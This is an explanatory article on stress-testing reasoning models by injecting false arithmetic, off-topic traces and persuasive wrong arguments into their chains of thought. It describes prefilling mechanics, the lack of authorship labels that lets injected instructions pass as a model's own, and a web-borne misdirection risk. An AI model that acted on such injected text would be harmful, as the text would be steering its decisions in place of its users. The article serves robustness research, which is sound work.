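# Injecting unhelpful text into a language model's reasoning as a test of robustness

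## Reasoning models and how text is put into their reasoning

Thought injection tests how robust a reasoning model is. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of thinking before it answers. A researcher inserts text into that thinking, such as a wrong calculation or the opening of a solution to a different problem, and the model continues from there. The researcher then compares the model's answers with those it gives without the inserted text. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an early systematic version of the test, which used questions in mathematics, science and programming.

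### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation of a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, puts an English token at three to four characters as a rule of thumb. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. For a question q and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

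p(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = p(x₁ | q) · p(x₂ | q, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on all the earlier tokens and none of the later ones, so a bad token is part of the input for every token after it. In ordinary generation the model cannot delete the bad token and can correct it only by writing more text, such as a sentence that retracts an earlier one.

Chat models work the same way, although the conversation on the screen hides it. Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens. A chat template turns a list of messages into that sequence, adding special markers to show where each user or assistant turn begins and, in many formats, where it ends. Each family of models has its own markers, and a model performs far worse with the wrong ones.

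### The trace and the response

Reasoning models have two further markers, one that opens the thinking and an end-of-thought marker that closes it. The text between them is the reasoning trace, and the text after them is the response, which contains the final answer. In Qwen3, a 2025 generation of Alibaba's models, the end-of-thought marker is token number 151668, and the sample code in Qwen's *Quickstart* separates trace from response by searching backwards through the output for that number. Since the trace comes first, every token of the response depends on it in the sense of the formula above. How much the trace actually influences the answer is a separate question, known as faithfulness.

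In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described how a model can learn to write in this format. The company trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to keeping to the format, with the reasoning between its two markers. DeepSeek-AI put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the outputs grew longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over its work. DeepSeek-AI called this an "aha moment" and gave an example in which the model stops partway through squaring an equation with nested roots and begins to re-evaluate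 the problem step by step. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of such traces, Marjanović and colleagues also found that "wait" and "alternatively" often signal this kind of reconsideration.

### Prefilling, step by step

Prefilling means supplying the first part of a model's output, so that the model continues from text it did not write. It is an ordinary software feature. Hugging Face gives the example of a developer who wants a reply in a particular data format and starts the reply with the format's first few characters.

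To inject text into a reasoning trace, a researcher runs the question through the chat template, which wraps it in markers and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researcher then adds the marker that opens the thinking, unless the template has already done so, and appends the chosen text. Yang and colleagues end the string there, without an end-of-thought marker, so that the model can keep thinking. The model takes the whole string as input and generates a continuation.

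*Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, a post by the Open R1 developer lewtun, shows the string that one small DeepSeek model receives for a simple arithmetic problem. The post is about a training problem, but it shows the parts of the string clearly. The table lists those parts in order, with the markers described in words, next to a version that contains an invented wrong line.

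| Position in the string | Clean run | Run with injection | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker: the text begins | marker: the text begins | chat template |
| 2 | marker: the user's turn opens | marker: the user's turn opens | chat template |
| 3 | What is 1+1? | What is 1+1? | user |
| 4 | marker: the assistant's turn opens | marker: the assistant's turn opens | chat template |
| 5 | marker: the thinking opens, then a line break | marker: the thinking opens, then a line break | chat template |
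| 6 | (nothing) | 1 plus 1 equals 3. | researcher |
| 7 | the rest of the trace, the end-of-thought marker, the response | the rest of the trace, the end-of-thought marker, the response | model |

In the clean run that lewtun printed, the model wrote five short sentences of thinking, ending with "1 plus 1 equals 2" and "Therefore, the answer is 2". It then wrote a response that repeated the addition and put the 2 in a box. In the run with injection, the model starts writing after the false sum. It might continue with "Wait, that should be 2" and reach the right answer, which counts as recovery, or it might continue with "So the answer is 3". Both continuations resemble text that reasoning models write. The test measures which is more likely for a given model and a given piece of injected text.

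The wrong line need not stand at the very beginning. A researcher can let the model write part of its own trace, cut it off and put the foreign text there. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, have a notation that covers both cases. With shortened symbols it reads:

(r, a) ~ M( · | q, [o, s])

Here M is the tested model, q is the question, o is the start of the model's own reasoning trace, and s is the inserted text. M then generates the rest of the reasoning, r, and the answer, a. When o is empty, the trace begins with s, as in the table.

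Small software details can spoil the procedure without producing an error message. The DeepSeek template that lewtun examined discards everything before the end-of-thought marker when a finished reply passes through it again, so text injected into the reasoning of such a reply would never reach the model. Hugging Face warns that prefilling the ordinary reply field closes the reasoning block before generation starts, and that only prefilling the separate reasoning field leaves it open. Researchers can check for these problems by printing the final string and reading it.

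### No label for the author

The injected text sits inside the assistant's turn, where the model's own reasoning goes. Markers in the string show whose turn it is, but nothing shows who wrote each token. The model computes the next token the same way whether it sampled the earlier tokens or a researcher typed them.

Where text is placed affects how a model treats it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the same instruction, to leave Lincoln out of a list, in different parts of the input. The model treated the instruction as the user's wish when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the reasoning trace, the model continued in the first person, as if the decision were its own.

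Without a label, a model has to infer from the text itself whether it wrote it. A capable model could notice a style it would seldom use, or an argument for something it would seldom favour. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some frontier models can partly tell inserted text from their own when asked. A model can therefore sometimes recognise injected text, but often it does not.

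### Why anyone would do this

Developers have said that reasoning models catch their own errors. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try another approach when the current one fails. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in a model's trace suggest that it does this but don't establish it, because a useful correction may not follow. A correct final answer doesn't establish it either, because there may have been no mistake to correct. The injection test checks the claim directly by planting a mistake in the model's reasoning and observing whether the model notices and repairs it.

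Researchers could instead collect the mistakes that models make on their own and measure how often the models repair them. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that this would be closer to everyday use, but noted that someone would have to find every mistake in a long trace, and that even defining a mistake is hard. When researchers plant a mistake, they know what and where it is, and they can give the same one to several models. The test is somewhat less realistic, however, because a model might never have written the planted text itself.

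The test also has a practical purpose, which has become more important as models have become agents that search the web and run programs. Li and Goyal point out that reasoning traces already contain many tokens that the model did not produce, such as tool outputs, code results and retrieved documents. They are also interested in having several models contribute to one trace. A large model might hand routine arithmetic to a small one, or a human overseer might steer the reasoning away from something unsafe. Any such scheme would work only if the model could use helpful outside text without being misled by unhelpful text. Yang and colleagues raise a related security concern, that a web page a model fetches while reasoning could contain text written to mislead it.

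Chat formats commonly mark a tool's output as coming from outside the model, but prefilled text has no such marking. A model that fails the injection test might therefore still handle a misleading search result well.

Other foreign text is inserted with no wrapping, and some of it is routine. Qwen3 has a "thinking budget", a cap on the length of the trace. The recipe in Qwen's *Quickstart* stops the model at the cap and, if the thinking is still open, appends a sentence in the model's voice: "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." The software then closes the thinking and the model writes its response. The printed demonstration sets the cap at 16 tokens, so the model has barely restated the request when the sentence is added. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), when a user switches reasoning off, the chat template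 inserts an empty, already closed thinking block, and the model goes straight to its response. Both are technically injections, with helpful text in the first case and no text in the second.

### Why the models are mostly open

To inject text, a researcher must control the exact string, including the part between the thinking markers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, allow this, but commercial services often do not. OpenAI decided in 2024 to show users a summary of o1's thinking instead of the raw text, and Yang and colleagues could test neither o1 nor Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-AI released R1 along with several smaller models distilled from it, meaning that they were trained on its output. These "R1-Distill" models appear throughout the literature. Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on five of them, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.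 Li and Goyal tested 15 open-weight models, including three of the same five and a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models that were well behind the frontier by late 2026.

### Where the test comes from

Researchers were corrupting chains of thought before reasoning models existed. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to the short chains that models of the time wrote on request, to test whether the answers depended on the chains. Work on self-correction from 2024 was mostly discouraging, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) recount in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their work without outside hints often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues found that models could fix an error once they knew its location but struggled to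 find the first error in a faulty chain. When von Recum and colleagues gave Tyen's error-finding tasks to newer models, the reasoning model QwQ-32B located between 53% and 95% of the errors, depending on the task, where GPT-4 had located between 17% and 62%. But R1-Distill models with 32 and 70 billion parameters did worse than GPT-4 on two of the five tasks. It is also easier to test whether a model can find an error in a finished chain than whether it can recover from one while still writing. Older models gave little opportunity to study recovery because their chains had only a few steps and ran more or less straight to the answer. A reasoning model's trace can go on for thousands of tokens and often doubles back, so from 2025 researchers could plant an error in a trace, let the model continue, and see whether it recovered before it answered.

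## Kinds of unhelpful text and how they are made

Researchers have injected text ranging from random characters to careful arguments for a wrong answer, and a model's score depends a good deal on which kind it gets. Here, text is unhelpful if a model that accepted it and continued from it would end up no closer to the correct answer than a model starting from nothing. The definition is based on the text's content, not its effect on accuracy. If only text that lowered accuracy counted, any text a model recovered from would be excluded from the test, and no model could pass.

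### Four kinds, from easy to hard to detect

Yang and colleagues sort unhelpful text into four kinds by what it takes to detect each one. They illustrate the kinds with a question that asks for p(8), where p(x) is a polynomial of degree 5 and p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n = 2, 3, …, 7. The correct answer is 3/56.

Uninformative text sounds like reasoning but has no content, so a reader can recognize it without knowing the question. One example begins "Okay, so I need to figure out the answer" and ends with a statement that the answer should follow. Yang and colleagues collected filler phrases from the traces of R1-Distill models, combined them by hand into 15 short ramblings, and spread these evenly over their 2,064 questions.

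Irrelevant text is reasoning about a different question. For example, the polynomial question is paired with a trace about photosynthesis, which concludes that plants make sugar. Yang and colleagues reused traces that R1-Distill models had produced on the test questions, assigning each one to a different question. This gave them 1,590 distinct traces. Even a quick comparison with the question reveals the mismatch.

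Misdirecting text is reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question. OpenAI's o4-mini changed each question just enough to change its answer. The researchers checked 50 of the altered questions by hand and confirmed that each was a different question with a different answer. Five R1-Distill models then worked on the altered questions, and their traces became the injected text. In the example, the altered problem is to find p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 with known values from n = 2 to n = 5. The trace reaches 1/15, which is the right answer to the altered problem. A reader has to compare the numbers with those in the original question to see what is wrong.

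Incorrect text addresses the right question but reaches a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues produced it with the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which makes many mistakes and which they did not otherwise test. They ran the model five times on each question, with a setting that made sampling more random, and kept one wrong trace if any run produced one. For the polynomial question, the trace restates the question correctly, gives p(8) = 1/9 as the answer and includes an assurance that the calculation can be trusted. A reader can find the error only by checking the algebra or solving the problem independently.

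### Smaller errors and better arguments

Von Recum and colleagues let a model reason for a while and then tampered with its latest step, rather than planting a whole trace. Their example problem is about a two-digit number. Writing a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original number. In one version they inserted random characters until these made up a third of the step, which made it unreadable. In another they replaced the step with a Wikipedia paragraph, in this case about slavery and the American constitution. They also tried a wrong step, the opening of a reasoning trace on an unrelated topic, and a fabricated fact, such as a supposed rule about multiplying any two-digit number by 9. An ordinary language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the pieces that had to fit the trace so far.

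The smallest error is a single arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write one such mistake for each question in two sets of mathematics problems. For any given question, they gave every model the same mistake, so differences between models could not come from differences in the text.

Li and Goyal instead gave each model text it had written itself. They took the model's reasoning trace on another question and, by default, injected the first fifth. They argue that it is hard to know in advance what will distract a given model, and that its own writing is a plausible candidate. A model that simply continues the injected trace will also solve the wrong problem, so the researchers don't need to check separately that the text is misleading. The drawback is that different models never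 take exactly the same test.

Arguments written to persuade are at the far end of the range. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark of seven tasks that include law, code and the review of scientific papers, used OpenAI's o3 to write flawed reasoning towards one specific wrong answer and a note explaining the flaw. GPT-5 then checked that each argument was sufficient to lead a reader to that answer, coherent apart from the flaw, and believable to a non-expert. In multiple-choice questions, the argument also had to support only one wrong option. Validation reduced the benchmark from 8,499 items to 7,186. Graduate students reviewed a random sample in pairs, and the two reviewers agreed on about 86% of the items.

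These additions complicate the ordering by difficulty. Yang and colleagues placed errors last because detecting them means checking a solution against the question. But 3 + 4 = 6 is false whatever the question is, and a reader can reject it faster than a trace about a slightly different polynomial. A wrong answer at the end of a long derivation is harder to detect. The table therefore orders the kinds by the work needed to detect them.

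| Injected text | Who used it | What it takes to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | von Recum and colleagues | reading the text |
| Uninformative rambling | Yang and colleagues | reading the text |
| Encyclopedia paragraph | von Recum and colleagues | a glance at the question |
| Reasoning about another question | Yang and colleagues; Li and Goyal; von Recum and colleagues | a glance at the question |
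| A false sum | Phan and colleagues | checking one line |
| A fabricated fact | von Recum and colleagues | checking one claim |
| Reasoning about an altered question | Yang and colleagues | comparing details with the question |
| A complete wrong solution | Yang and colleagues | checking the whole solution |
| A persuasive argument for a wrong answer | Han and colleagues | checking the whole argument for a concealed flaw |

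### Cases that strain the definition

The four names overlap, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Reasoning about an altered question is also incorrect reasoning, because it misstates the question. Reasoning about an unrelated topic such as photosynthesis also misdirects the model, but takes it further from the original question. The names are best treated as labels for how the researchers made the text.

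All 15 uninformative ramblings state that an answer has been found, and five include the heading "Final Answer", which R1-Distill models commonly write when they are about to finish. The ramblings contain no information about the polynomial, but they do signal that the work is over. A model that stops and guesses after one may be responding mainly to that signal rather than to the lack of content. A couple also mention going through the options, which makes little sense on a programming task.

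An irrelevant trace can end with the right answer by accident. The photosynthesis trace ends with option C, so a model that copied the letter would be counted as having recovered on any other multiple-choice question whose answer is C. Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which their largest model had succeeded despite a short irrelevant injection, and attributed 5 of them to chance.

Paraphrased reasoning is not unhelpful by the definition above, and von Recum and colleagues classed it as benign. They had a language model reword the reasoning so far, and compared 100 of the rewritten traces with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning had not changed. Yet paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other six interventions, apparently because it removed hesitant phrases and the models continued in the more confident style. A drop in accuracy therefore does not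 by itself show that a model was misled by false content. A harmless rewording is a useful control for measuring how much of a drop comes from the change of style alone.

Text meant to be wrong can also turn out to be correct. Von Recum and colleagues print an example of a wrong step, which states that putting a 5 in front of the number gives 500 plus the number, and that this is 12 less than nine times the number. Both statements are true, since the number is 64 and 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. A model that accepted this step would look robust without having resisted an error. One example can't show how often this happened, but it suggests that text from a language model told to make a mistake needs checking before anyone counts recoveries from it.

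### How construction confounds the results

Unhelpful texts of different kinds usually differ in other ways as well, so if a model copes with one kind and not another, the kind of text may not be the reason.

Unhelpful texts also differ in length. The ramblings Yang and colleagues used are a few sentences long, while a full reasoning trace is far longer. To study length, the researchers cut the irrelevant and misdirecting traces to 10%, 33% and 66% of their original size. They left the incorrect traces whole, because cutting one might remove the error and leave a correct start to the problem. If short irrelevant text and incorrect text have different effects, the cause could therefore be the kind of text, its length, or whether it reaches an answer, which a full trace normally does and the first tenth of one normally doesn't.

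The kinds of text also differ in author and style. In the same experiments, people assembled the ramblings, the R1-Distill models under test wrote the irrelevant and misdirecting traces, and a small, weaker model wrote the incorrect ones at a setting that encourages mistakes. If models recover badly from incorrect text, the cause could be either the errors or the weaker model's writing style.

The need for wrong traces also limits which questions the test can include. Yang and colleagues had to drop every question that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly in all five attempts, which left 1,240 of the 2,064. They kept 188 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in one dataset but only 146 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics set. The remaining questions are harder than the full collection, so accuracy with incorrect text needs to be compared with accuracy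 on the same questions without it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, show how far such a confound can mislead. They altered one step in a model's written reasoning, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a Google chat model without special reasoning training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they changed numbers and arithmetic operations. On two other collections, the exam questions of MMLU and the harder puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard, they used five verbal manipulations:

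- asserting a wrong answer with confidence
- ruling out the right answer
- reversing a conclusion
- drawing a false analogy
- denying a premise

The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. From these figures alone, numerical errors might seem nearly harmless and verbal ones dangerous.

Jia and Mu then tested the missing combinations. Verbal errors on GSM8K misled the model only 6.5% of the time, and numerical errors on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard misled it 64.5% of the time. In a regression over 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered either, since adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as more than doubling it.

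The 0.8% is easy to overinterpret, though. On that hard arithmetic task, verbal errors misled the model in only 18.6% of cases, about 46 percentage points less than numerical errors did. On two other tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical errors did slightly less harm than verbal ones. Jia and Mu argue that a changed number matters when the task depends on the calculation and is otherwise noise. Averaging over many tasks mostly hides this difference. The choice of text still matters, but its effect depends on the task, so a researcher who uses a different kind of text for each dataset cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the task.

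Injected text can distort the scoring. Jia and Mu at first counted a continuation as self-correction if it contained a word such as "wait" or "actually". Some of the text they had injected in MMLU already contained such words, so the rule counted corrections the model had not made. They switched to using a language model as the judge.

Some of these problems have simple remedies. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) needed wrong traces that resembled right ones, for a task in which a model monitors finished reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted a wrong answer partway through a correct trace and carried it to the conclusion with as few edits as possible. The edited traces had to stay within 15% of the original length, contain no give-away phrases such as "I made a mistake", and reach a different final answer. The length rule was met by 96.6% of the traces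 for law-school admission questions but only 54.6% for graduate-level science questions, because Gemini sometimes had to restructure a long derivation to make the error carry through. Strict matching therefore discards more of the long derivations, which may be the ones of most interest in a test of reasoning.

### Unhelpful text in the prompt

Much research that sounds like injection into a model's reasoning instead puts the unhelpful text in the user's message. The simplest version adds distractors to the question. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic puzzles whose solution always took four steps. Most models were unaffected by 32 extra rules, and Qwen3.5-9B still solved every puzzle with 128, but the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% with 64. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested distractors such as random documents and old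 chat history. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, but the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the reasoning and the lower the accuracy. This effect of resemblance fits the ordering of Yang and colleagues, in which text close to the question is harder to dismiss.

Another version puts flawed reasoning into the worked examples that a prompt may include to show a model how to solve a type of problem. Von Recum and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that this could increase errors. Zhou and colleagues did not alter the model's own reasoning on the new question.

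The test most similar to injection puts a partial solution containing a mistake in the prompt and asks the model to finish it. The text may be identical to an injection, but it appears in the prompt instead of the model's reasoning. When Han and colleagues gave closed models the flawed arguments in the conversation, the models often attributed them to the user. Finding a mistake in supplied work therefore doesn't establish that a model would catch the same mistake in its own trace.

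### Fragile Thoughts

The broadest test of this kind is by Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*. Since it needs only a prompt, they could include closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among their 13. Each model received a GSM8K problem with the beginning of a solution, once correct and once altered, and had to complete it. The researchers used 100 problems for each of five alterations:

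- MathError gives one equation a false result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
- UnitConversion switches units midway, for example by turning 240 minutes into 14,400 seconds.
- Sycophancy keeps the correct equation and adds that the problem's author believes a false one.
- SkippedSteps removes part of the solution and asks for the answer at once.
- ExtraSteps keeps the solution and pads it with irrelevant remarks.

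The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for eight models and the average change for all 13. The eight are those whose developers publish their size, with at most one detail about it missing.

| Model | Parameters | MathError | UnitConversion | Sycophancy | SkippedSteps | ExtraSteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
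| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | −29 | −6 | −2 | −10 | +3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | −5 | −5 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | −3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | −8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685 billion | −6 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Larger models are much more robust to false arithmetic, but size helps far less against a change of units. Aravindan and Kejriwal measured robustness as accuracy with the altered solution divided by accuracy with the correct one. In their fitted lines, a tenfold increase in parameters raises this ratio by 0.194 for MathError, 0.065 for UnitConversion and 0.006 for ExtraSteps. The slopes depend partly on guessed sizes for closed models, up to 2 trillion parameters, but the open models alone show the same broad pattern.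 Each test used 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The five alterations also differ in how much of the correct solution they leave in place. In the printed examples of ExtraSteps, the padded text still contains the final answer, so a model only has to find it. That may explain the tiny effect just as well as an ability to ignore noise. UnitConversion can instead make a model look less robust than it is, because the altered line is true. Some questions ask only how long something takes, and Aravindan and Kejriwal caution that a model that answers in seconds has arguably made no mistake.

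Models differed in how they treated a partial solution given in the prompt. When the solution contained a false subtraction, Gemini 3 Flash redid the calculation and wrote that "the partial solution had a typo". GPT-4o-mini, given a false addition, built on it without comment and got the problem wrong. SkippedSteps puts a different pressure on the model by ending its text with "Therefore, the answer is:". When that ending came one step into a problem about two people's ages, Ministral 3B skipped the remaining work and guessed 17, but the correct answer was 19. On a similar problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out the missing steps before answering.

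## Leaving the reasoning open or closing it

After injecting a text, a researcher can leave the reasoning open or close it with the end-of-thought marker. If the reasoning is left open, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the model can keep thinking and correct the text before it answers, so the test measures recovery. Adding the marker makes the next token part of the response, so the test measures how closely the answer follows the reasoning before it. Xiong and colleagues study this dependence in their draft-to-answer tests, which a later section covers.

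### One false sum, both ways

In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns 9 × $2 = $18. Suppose a researcher injects this text: "3 + 4 = 6, so 10 eggs are left, and 10 × 2 = 20."

If the thinking stays open, the model might write "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7", redo the subtraction, close its thinking and answer $18. It might also accept the wrong sum and answer $20. If the researcher closes the thinking, the model immediately starts writing its response to the user. It will answer $20 if it summarizes the trace, but it could also redo the problem in its response and reach $18.

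| Thinking after the injected text | Final answer | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|
| open | $18 | the model recovered |
| open | $20 | the model failed to recover |
| closed | $20 | the answer followed the text |
| closed | $18 | the answer departed from the text |

Whether $20 is a bad result depends on the purpose of the test. If the goal is a robust model, $20 is a failure in both versions, though a less serious one when the model had no chance to think. But $20 after closed thinking is reassuring to someone who reads traces to find out how a model reached its answers, because it means the trace affected the answer. Averaging open and closed runs would mix robustness with the trace's influence on the answer.

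Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, a paper on shortening reasoning, measured how much accuracy falls when the thinking is closed but the text stays the same. Qwen3-1.7B worked on 387 mathematics questions until its answer settled, meaning that it gave the same answer four times in a row when asked at successive paragraph breaks. Closing the thinking at that point and letting the model write a response gave an accuracy 3.9 percentage points lower than letting it think on. Returning the settled answer without writing a response gave an accuracy 13.7 points lower. Writing a response therefore recovered almost 10 points, which suggests that some reasoning took place in the response. The model had written all this text itself, so the figures don't measure the effect of injected errors.

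### Reasoning after the marker

Reasoning in the response is a problem for closed tests, because the answer may then come from that new reasoning and not from the injected text. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied how often a model keeps reasoning after someone else inserts the end-of-thought marker. Their subject was early exit, which aims to save computing time by ending the thinking once the answer looks settled. They cut off the models' own reasoning and injected no unhelpful text, but a closed injection test relies on the same marker.

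The researchers compared two early-exit methods. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait" and ends the thinking if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds 95%. DynaSoR prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and ends the thinking when three in a row agree. The researchers also inserted the marker if a model ran out of its thinking budget. The 2,087 questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, the AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 competitions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

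The main measure is the percentage of questions on which the model writes another end-of-thought marker in its response, as if it were still thinking. This never happened when a model closed its thinking by itself. The table gives the percentages averaged over the five benchmarks, first for all questions and then for only those on which the early-exit method ended the thinking.

| Model | DEER, all questions | DynaSoR, all questions | DEER, early exits | DynaSoR, early exits |
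|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 16.3 | 28.4 | 22.1 | 43.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 | 45.6 | 24.7 |

Two of these models have 14 billion parameters but very different rates, so size can't be the whole explanation. Koh and colleagues suggest that training matters too.

The text before the second marker looks like ordinary thinking. In the eight AIME cases from R1-Distill 14B with DEER, this text had a median length of 4,674 tokens, with 22 uses of "Wait". The text after the marker had a median length of 463 tokens and no uses of "Wait". The rate also rose with the amount of reasoning that the early exit removed. For the same model and method on MATH-500, it was low when the exit removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths. This is a concern for closed injection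 tests, because they replace nearly all of the model's own thinking with a short injected text followed by a marker.

Counting second markers also misses reasoning that a model does in its response. When Koh and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B an empty, closed thinking block, it never wrote another marker, but its responses averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after full thinking. It answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.5% after full thinking. QwQ-32B wrote another marker in 60.3% of these runs, and it scored 79.7% without a thinking phase and 83.1% with one. A model like that could do well in a closed test with completely irrelevant text by solving the problem in its response, so its correct answers would not show that it had detected anything wrong with the text.

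### Making the marker count

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models paid too little attention to the inserted marker. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens. Each earlier token gets a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The researchers added a constant α to the marker's score whenever the model computed a token of the response:

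s′(i, m) = s(i, m) + α

Here i is a position in the response, m is the marker's position, and s is the original score. The change multiplies the marker's weight relative to every other token's by e^α. This factor is about 7 for α = 2, their usual setting, and about 55 for α = 4, which they used for R1-Distill 14B.

With DEER, the correction reduced that model's rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and its average response from 1,252 to 667 tokens, while accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. With DynaSoR, the rate fell from 28.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 74.0% to 70.0%. The correction did less for QwQ-32B, whose rate with DEER fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. Koh and colleagues think this model has learned to write second markers for reasons other than weak attention. The effect depended on adding the constant to the marker itself, since adding it to the token just before the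 marker led to more second markers and longer responses.

The extra reasoning had often helped. On the 99 MATH-500 questions where R1-Distill 14B had written a second marker, the correction lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Losing that reasoning is a drawback for early exit, but it might be an advantage in a closed injection test, where the aim is to find out what the model answers from the text alone.

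A much simpler change worked even better on the same DEER traces. Before the marker, Koh and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model would now present its final answer. The rate of second markers fell to 0.1%, and accuracy was 74.6%. Qwen's recipe for enforcing a thinking budget includes a similar sentence. Forbidding the model to write a second marker worked far less well. The average response grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%, so the reasoning evidently continued without the marker.

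### Errors that survive the thinking

Open tests have a related ambiguity, because a model can finish its thinking without correcting the error and still give the right answer. In one example from Phan and colleagues, they injected 3 + 4 = 6, and the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model ended its thinking with $20 but then gave the correct answer, $18.

The three R1-Distill models usually ended their thinking wrong but then gave a right response. This happened in 55% to 78% of cases with a false sum injected into GSM8K problems, and in 41% to 59% of cases on MATH-500. The models corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6% of the GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within the trace in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and 81.9% of the MATH-500 cases, and only in the response in another 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively. The R1-Distill models therefore look either very fragile or fairly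 robust on GSM8K, depending on whether a correct response after wrong thinking counts as recovery.

Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the error internally without writing this down. A simpler possibility is that they ignore the trace and solve the problem again in the response. To test this, the researchers hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning, and separately made the response begin with "Based on my thinking above". In both tests, the model still gave some right answers after wrong reasoning. The second test is weak evidence, since a model can write the phrase and then recalculate anyway. Hiding the question is a better control, although the model may still be able to redo the calculation if the trace repeats the numbers.

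Something similar happens in models that reason about images. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested models with false statements about a picture and reports that about a quarter of the thinking blocks that settled on the wrong answer were followed by a correct final answer. Yang and colleagues also found that models sometimes recovered in the response, and a later section gives the counts.

### Text that sounds finished

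Leaving out the marker doesn't guarantee that the model will keep thinking. The model can write the marker itself as its next token, in which case it reasons no more than if the marker had been included. It is more likely to do this if the injected text ends the way its own traces usually end, which in mathematics is often with a boxed answer. When Koh and colleagues let their four models think without interruption on MATH-500, the last boxed answer came within five characters of the end of the trace in 60% to 87% of runs, depending on the model. This evidence is indirect, because the models had written those endings themselves. The complete wrong solution that Yang and colleagues print also ends with a boxed answer, 1/9, and the heading "Final Answer".

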